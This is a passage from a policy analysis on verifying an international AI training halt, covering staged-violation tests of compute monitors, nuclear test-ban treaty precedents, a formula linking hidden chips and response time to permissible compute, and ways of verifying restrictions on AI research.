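1. A test team from neutral countries chooses a site, a date and a disguise at random. It gives both governments a hash of the plan, so that a real violator cannot claim afterwards that its run was a test.
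2. The site's owner trains a model on scrambled data. This works the chips in much the same way as real training but produces a useless model.
3. The monitors carry on as usual. They pass if they raise a credible alarm about that site by day 15.
4. The team reveals the plan before anyone takes action against the owner, and inspectors check that the owner has deleted the model.

Suppose the monitors catch all 29 staged violations. If their true detection rate were 90%, the chance of catching all 29 would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. The result therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. To support a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they would have to catch 299 out of 299.

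A perfect score is a harsh requirement, because even a good system will probably miss one. The parties could run more tests and allow a few misses, with the same confidence that the true rate is at least 90%:

| Staged violations | Misses allowed | Chance that a system with a 95% rate passes | Chance that a system with a 99% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
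| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |

The parties should fix the number of tests in advance. If they repeated the series of 29 tests until the system passed, a system that caught only 90% of violations would have a 38% chance of passing within ten attempts. They should start a new series only after engineers have changed the equipment.

Twenty-nine tests of one disguise provide little evidence about the others, and a real violator would pick the disguise that worked best. Testing five kinds of violation would take 145 tests, 29 for each. Using 100,000 H100s for 15 days costs $72 million at $2 per chip-hour, so 29 full-size tests would cost $2.1 billion. With 5,000 chips, they would cost about $100 million. Smaller runs are usually harder to spot, so a good detection rate on them would be strong evidence that monitors could detect bigger ones. The parties would still want a few full-size tests at random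 times over a year, since monitors who knew a test was under way would be unusually alert.

The test team also needs to measure how often monitors raise false alarms. It could give them records from several hundred jobs, some lawful and some disguised training, and ask for a verdict on each before revealing the answers. If none of 299 lawful jobs raised an alarm, the parties could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 lawful jobs, which 1,000 declared sites would supply in three weeks if each were checked once a week.

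### Attacking the equipment

Staged violations test the monitors only against disguises the test team has thought of, and independent attackers might find others. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest should try to break each design. The attackers would need months with the hardware, because a cheating government would have that long.

An intelligence agency that found a flaw in the verification equipment might keep it secret to use later. The parties can reduce this problem by having each side look for the flaws it fears. American experts would try to defeat the equipment meant for Chinese sites, because they want it to catch cheating there. Chinese experts would look for ways the same equipment could leak China's secrets. The roles would be reversed for American sites.

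Detection of undeclared sites is much harder to test, because nobody will build 29 secret data centers with 100,000 chips each for practice. But intelligence agencies can take one measurement with little extra effort. Before the other country submits its chip register, each agency would list every data center it knows of there. If the list included 170 of the 200 sites later declared, the agency would have found 85% of the sites that nobody was hiding. It should expect to find a smaller share of disguised sites.

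The same drills can measure how quickly officials respond to an alarm, from requesting an inspection to ordering a power cut at the site. The results would replace guesses about how long it takes to confirm a violation and act on it. They would reveal less about how long governments take to decide, because accusing a nuclear power is much easier in a drill than in reality.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

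Joint trials at each other's test sites helped the United States and the Soviet Union rescue a treaty. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from March 1976. They promised to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the size of some past explosions once both had ratified it. Neither ratified it at the time, so neither got the data that would have helped it check the other's compliance. Both said they would respect the limit anyway, and they continued testing.

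American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant seismic readings, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than Nevada's, so Soviet bombs seemed larger than they were. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of a likely violation. American intelligence lowered its estimates in 1986, but officials still described the uncertainty as a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The administration would not let the treaty take effect until verification improved.

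The two governments resolved this with the Joint Verification Experiment. On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which showed the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismometers, and the teams used both methods so they could compare them.

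In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that allowed each side to take measurements on the other's territory for any test planned above 50 kilotons, and to examine the rock for any above 35. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it took effect on December 11, 1990. The experiment helped bring this about, as did much better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev.

Two explosions were far too few to establish a detection rate, but they let each side check its methods against explosions it had measured at close range and gain experience working at the other's site. AI monitors could make the same kind of mistake as the American seismologists if they worked out the relation between power use and computing on Nvidia chips and then applied it to a data center full of Huawei chips. Each government could run an agreed job at one of its own sites while the other measured the computing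 it used, and then reveal the true figure.

The two governments put off exchanging data until ratification, although the data might have made ratification easier. An AI agreement should require calibration data at the start of the halt. The delay in ratification also meant that the United States never used its new verification rights in the Soviet Union, which carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

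### A network that came before its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It requires that, when it takes effect, its verification system be "capable of meeting the verification requirements of this Treaty". It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, a preparatory organization in Vienna has built most of the system, with more than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories ready. The stations monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and collect traces of radioactive material.

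The long wait has allowed engineers to test the network in use, with earthquakes providing daily practice. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, more than 20 stations recorded it, although the explosion was smaller than one kiloton and the network was far from complete. The network has detected all five North Korean tests since then. In 2014 the organization rehearsed an inspection in Jordan, where inspectors spent five weeks searching about 1,000 square kilometers for signs of a fictional explosion.

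The treaty's condition is a good model for ending an AI halt because it requires a capable verification system before the rules change. But it sets no detection rate, so governments could disagree about whether the system meets the condition. An AI agreement should use the same wording and add numerical standards and a testing procedure.

In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test range, several of the network's Russian stations stopped sending data, and Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary. An AI agreement could include a rule that any such gap counts against the host country in assessments of readiness. Better technology also did not resolve the political disagreement over the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when the network was at an early stage, and has not voted on it again even though the network has improved greatly.

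### Tools that have never met frontier training

During a halt, monitors would have no frontier training runs to practice on. They would use their equipment on inference, small approved runs and staged violations. Then, on the first day after resumption, they would have to monitor huge training runs on new chips, perhaps with methods that nobody had used when engineers designed the equipment. By contrast, the seismic stations that detect nuclear tests still had earthquakes to record after most countries stopped testing.

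Parts of the system could still be tested during the halt. A full-size run on scrambled data produces much the same readings on a meter or a network tap as a real one. Even under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could train for six hours, long enough to compare the readings with the true amount of computing. Inspectors could also practice on real models during the smaller supervised runs that MIRI's draft allows. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that a system could start by checking models only after training and gradually extend to earlier phases.

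Tests run during the halt cannot cover training methods that nobody has invented yet. MIRI's restrictions on research would limit how many new methods appear, but without them, monitors' tools could be years out of date by the time the halt ends. Good test results are therefore evidence only about the chips and methods tested, and monitors would have to repeat the tests whenever developers changed either.

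The other part of the objection is that a halt removes the urgency to pay for verification. The record from nuclear testing is mixed. The unverified pause from 1958 to 1961 led to a serious American research program on detection, and governments have funded the Vienna network for three decades without a treaty in force. But that network took far longer to build than an AI halt is likely to last, and a government content with the halt could underfund the work.

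Governments could protect the budget by writing it into the agreement. A levy of one cent an hour on each of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the assumed rental price, would raise about $1.75 billion a year. During a halt, many engineers who know how frontier training works and how someone might disguise it would have less to do. Governments could hire them to test the equipment by attacking it.

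## Setting the training cap at what can be policed

Tests during the halt would probably give mixed results. Monitors might catch nearly every staged violation at large data centers but still not know where 100,000 chips are. Keeping the whole halt would then forbid some computing that monitors could police, while lifting it entirely would permit some that they could not. Governments could instead allow as much computing as monitors can police now, and allow more as monitoring improves.

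### A formula for the limit

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much computing that is. The model is constructed here for illustration and comes from no treaty draft. Suppose that a violator can use every unaccounted-for chip, and can also divert a small share of the lawful chips without anyone noticing. It trains until somebody stops it. The agreement protects its members only if the violator cannot finish a significant run by then:

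(U × r + d × P) × T < S

S is the size of the significant run, and T is the time from the start of a violation until somebody stops it. U is the number of unaccounted-for chips, which comes from the chip count, and r is the useful speed of each. P is the total computing that governments allow to run, and d is the share of it that owners could divert unnoticed. Solving for P gives the limit:

P = (S/T − U × r) / d

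The result is in FLOP per second, and dividing it by r turns it into H100-equivalents.

This example assumes that a violator already has 100,000 missing chips, each performing 4×10^14 FLOP per second, that it could divert 1% of running chips unnoticed, and that stopping a violation takes 60 days, a week longer than the earlier guess for the United States or China. If a significant training run is 10^27 FLOP, finishing one in 60 days takes about 482,000 H100-equivalents, so the violator would have to divert another 382,000. It could do that unnoticed only if more than 38 million were running, so the limit is 38 million running H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice the world's stock at the end of 2025, but less than the 52 million projected for the end of 2026.

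If the significant run is 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives a negative number. The missing chips alone could do 2×10^26 FLOP in 60 days, so switching off every declared data center would not make the agreement safe. Before allowing any training, governments would have to find more than half of the missing chips or become able to stop a violation within 29 days.

The choice of S therefore matters a great deal, and S is the least certain input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and their compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would grow from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in about a year and a half. A government that wanted to stop any model clearly better than today's best might set S at about 3×10^26 FLOP, which would limit the world to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

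### Which improvement helps most

| Change to the example | Limit if S is 10^27 FLOP | Limit if S is 3×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 million | 4.5 million |
| Stop violations in 30 days | 86 million | 19 million |
| Cut unnoticed diversion to 0.5% | 76 million | 9 million |
| Find half of the missing chips | 43 million | 9.5 million |

Halving the time always raises the limit most. The resulting limit is exactly twice what finding half of the missing chips would give. Halving the time also raises the limit more than halving the diversion does, because it leaves less time for hidden chips as well as diverted ones to run. Governments spend most of the 60 days deciding, so an agreed rule for automatic shutdowns might raise the limit more than better meters would. Finding missing chips adds little when the limit is already high, but it matters a great deal when the hidden chips could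 nearly finish the run alone.

The same model also gives a cap on single training runs. A developer could lawfully train up to the cap and then continue on hidden or diverted chips, so only the remaining FLOP would have to be done illegally. If 20 million H100-equivalents were running, a violator could do about 6.2×10^26 FLOP in 60 days. If a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as significant, the cap could be at most 3.8×10^26 FLOP.

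That figure assumes monitors would be as effective under the higher cap. They may not be, since a violator could disguise illegal training as lawful training. If unnoticed diversion rose from 1% to 2%, 20 million chips would be slightly too many at any cap.

### What the model leaves out

- The number of missing chips is itself an estimate. With the error in the earlier illustrative count, a cautious government would assume about 218,000 missing chips instead of 100,000, and the limit would fall to 26 million. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the median estimate for a secret project at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 19 days.
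- Hidden chips may be faster than the model assumes. At the speed that Scher and colleagues use, the limit would be 9 million.
- One value of T covers every violation. Governments could probably stop a company at a declared site in days, so the limit could be far higher if the only worry were companies that cheat against their own government's wishes.
- The model assumes that the violator can combine all its hidden and diverted chips in one efficient run. Chips scattered over many sites would do worse.
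- Detection is a matter of probability, whereas the formula treats 1% as a sharp line and 60 days as a guarantee. The parties could define T as the time within which they stopped, say, 90% of staged violations.
- The formula is about new training only. It ignores harm from models that already exist, and it cannot show whether a permitted run is safe.

The parties should therefore use the formula to compare options and to see which measurement is keeping the limit low. They should not treat 38 million as a safe number.

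### The significant run gets smaller

The limit also falls over time, even if monitoring stays the same, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a significant run needs. Scher and colleagues assume that this compute falls threefold each year. At that rate, the significant run in the example would need 3.3×10^26 FLOP after one year, and the limit would drop from 38 million H100-equivalents to 6 million. After 17 months it would reach zero. If 20 million chips were running, they would exceed the limit after five months. To keep the limit at 38 million, monitors would have to cut the time they take to stop a violation from 60 days to 20 in the first year and to less than seven in the second.

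Governments could thus reach readiness and then lose it even if no equipment failed and nobody broke the rules. Researchers cannot unlearn a method, and *The Closing Window* classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but it rates the subversion of monitoring hardware, which engineers can replace, as reversible.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computing needed for pre-training halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to about 6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a rate of about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after subtracting the effect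 of cheaper hardware.

Newer estimates that include post-training are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the least computing any model used to reach a given test score fell from 2023 to 2025. The fall is 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the paper combines its results. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

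The newest broad estimate is Ho's, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* from February 2026. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, but he calls the evidence shoddy. Few developers publish how much computing they used, and some trend lines are based on a handful of models. Parker Whitfill has also argued that one of Ho's papers may have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

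### Whether a cap slows the fall

These rates describe years in which training runs were growing quickly, and they might not continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress came from two changes that help larger runs more. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer needed about a sixth as much computing as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and one twenty-sixth as much at 3×10^16. A developer who could not scale up would have missed most of the gain.

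Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how a limit on run size would slow algorithmic progress. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,000-fold at the scale developers actually used, but it would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The computing needed for a given result would then have halved every 13 months instead of about every seven. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

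| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Basis | Limit after 6 months | Limit after 12 months | Limit reaches zero after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, run size held fixed | 25 million | 15 million | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 18 million | 6 million | 17 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 5 million | 0 | 8 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI, expected rate | 0.8 million | 0 | 6 months |

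A halt would probably put the world nearer the top of the table than the bottom, but it is hard to say how near. The experiments behind the slower rate went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the study extrapolated over five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models. It also did not measure improvements in training data or post-training. Ho thinks better data may explain most recent progress, since models kept improving in 2025 even though training runs grew little.

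Some of the data come from other models, as in distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the training computing. During a halt, a violator could still imitate the best existing models but would have no stronger model to copy. Distillation would therefore make it possible to match today's frontier with little computing, but would help much less in surpassing it.

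Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which an average rate does not show. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would take the limit in the example from 38 million to zero at once, and governments might not learn of it until someone had used it.

### Verifying restrictions on research

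Governments could try to slow the fall by restricting AI research. MIRI's draft would ban work that advances frontier capabilities, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that a limit on computing alone would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms, until even consumer computers became dangerous.

How anybody would check such a ban is the subject of Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He leaves open which research to prohibit and catalogs 28 methods of verification:

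| Purpose | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Watch declared companies and labs | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Check what declared chips do | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, scanning of AI conversations for banned research |
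| Keep dangerous knowledge from spreading | 3 | Better security for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

Many of these methods have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, giving them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Governments could start quickly with whistleblower programs, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees, but most methods that check what chips are doing need further development. Scher acknowledges that a few of the listed methods are weak. For instance, scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, though he would still use them to decide where to look further.

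The main difficulty is that early research takes so little equipment. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would register is twice that size, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters that small.

Two things make the task easier than this suggests. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. If monitors reviewed the code of every large declared run, a violator could not use those clusters to test or apply a secret method. There are also few people to watch. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IX* quotes David Luan, who led an Amazon AI lab, as saying that the number of people he would trust with a giant budget to build a frontier model is "sub-150".

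Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, because investors and most researchers would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would stretch the 17 months in the example to about 14 years. That estimate is optimistic, since ten researchers rarely make ten times as much progress as one. But even a ban with many violators could delay progress by years.

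AI systems that can do the research would weaken the whole scheme. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret data center could then devise and run experiments with hardly any staff to interview or recruit as informants, and he considers such sites the hardest problem. But a government can monitor an AI system much more closely than a person without violating anyone's rights. He is uncertain whether countries could verify the restrictions.

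### Objections to restricting research

Some objections are political. Software that records everything a researcher does could help a government suppress dissent or legitimate science, as Scher himself warns. Officials would also have to predict which projects might advance AI, and would sometimes ban harmless work. *The Closing Window* adds that states may refuse to open classified research programs to inspectors, and scientists could move to countries outside the agreement.

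Forethought questions whether a research ban is necessary. If most algorithmic progress depends on larger runs, a hard cap blocks much of it, and the case for policing researchers is weaker. The same reasoning counts against Plan A's proposal to raise the cap while holding algorithms back, because larger runs would make new methods easier to notice and allow the use of others that do not work at a smaller scale. In any gradual resumption, each increase in the cap might therefore speed up the fall in the compute needed for a significant run.

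Plan A puts openness ahead of prohibition. As *Total research transparency would be nice* explains, governments would review the published research and then discuss what to ban. Monitors would then know how far the size of a significant training run had fallen, which they could only guess at if the best methods were secret. But a hidden project would learn every method as soon as lawful researchers published it. Forethought points out that a violator could also use all the banned techniques at once.

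Steering research may be more practical than banning it. Forethought suggests favoring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software that runs badly on the older chips a hidden project would have. Both would help lawful developers more than violators. They would also be much less intrusive than monitoring thousands of scientists, but nobody has shown that governments could reliably predict which methods violators will remain unable to use.

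### Raising the limit in steps or all at once

Under an all-or-nothing rule, the cap would stay at 10^24 FLOP until the whole system met the standard. The rule is simple to explain and hard to erode, since nobody can argue for a small exception. It also keeps lawful training rare, so a large run at a declared site is suspicious in itself.

Waiting has a drawback, however, even for governments that care only about safety. On the earlier schedule, the test results arrive after 30 months. If the FLOP needed kept falling threefold a year, a significant run that once took 10^27 FLOP would by then take 6.4×10^25, which 31,000 chips could finish in 60 days. Perhaps 40,000 of the 100,000 hidden chips would have broken down without replacement, but the remaining 60,000 would still be more than enough. An all-or-nothing halt without limits on research could therefore leave governments further from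 readiness than when it began.

Permitting training gradually would bring back some of AI's benefits sooner. It would also let monitors practice on real training runs of increasing size, which a halt would not. They could measure how much computing power an owner can divert unnoticed under a cap of 10^25 FLOP before anyone proposed 10^26, and a mistake at 10^25 would do less harm. Governments that wanted to train would have a reason to keep improving monitors' access, because each improvement would earn them a higher limit.

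The main argument against raising the cap in steps is that each step adds lawful activity in which a violation can be hidden. Plan A would let computing grow fourfold a year under tradable permits, and *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If owners could divert 1% of that unnoticed, they would have 50 million, more than twice the world's stock at the end of 2025. Although an illegal run would have to be larger to matter by then, because the most capable lawful models would be far ahead of today's, monitors would still need to detect diversions much smaller than 1%.

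Steps are also easier to take than to reverse. Forethought makes this point about hardware, since governments can always add chips later but would have to destroy valuable data centers if they had built too many. A limit that fell from 38 million chips to 6 million within a year would require owners to switch off machines they had just paid for. They would lobby hard against it, and a government that depended on those machines would be tempted to find that the significant run had not shrunk.

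The formula gives less support to Forethought's preference for holding back hardware rather than software. Ten million additional lawful chips would give a violator 100,000 more, while a threefold improvement in software would make every hidden chip three times as useful. Forethought concedes that software is more likely to leak to secret projects, but it worries more about the agreement collapsing. A government should therefore be stricter about software if it expects the agreement to last, and stricter about chips if it expects the agreement to fail.

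If governments do raise the limit in steps, they could issue permits that last, say, six months and lapse unless new measurements support them. A deadlock would then lower the limit. Governments should also set each step at a level that will still hold when the permits expire. In the example, a limit that has to hold for six months would be 18 million H100-equivalents if the yearly fall is threefold, or 5 million if it is tenfold, instead of 38 million. No step is safe while someone could use the missing chips alone to finish a significant run before being stopped, however well monitors perform at the declared sites.
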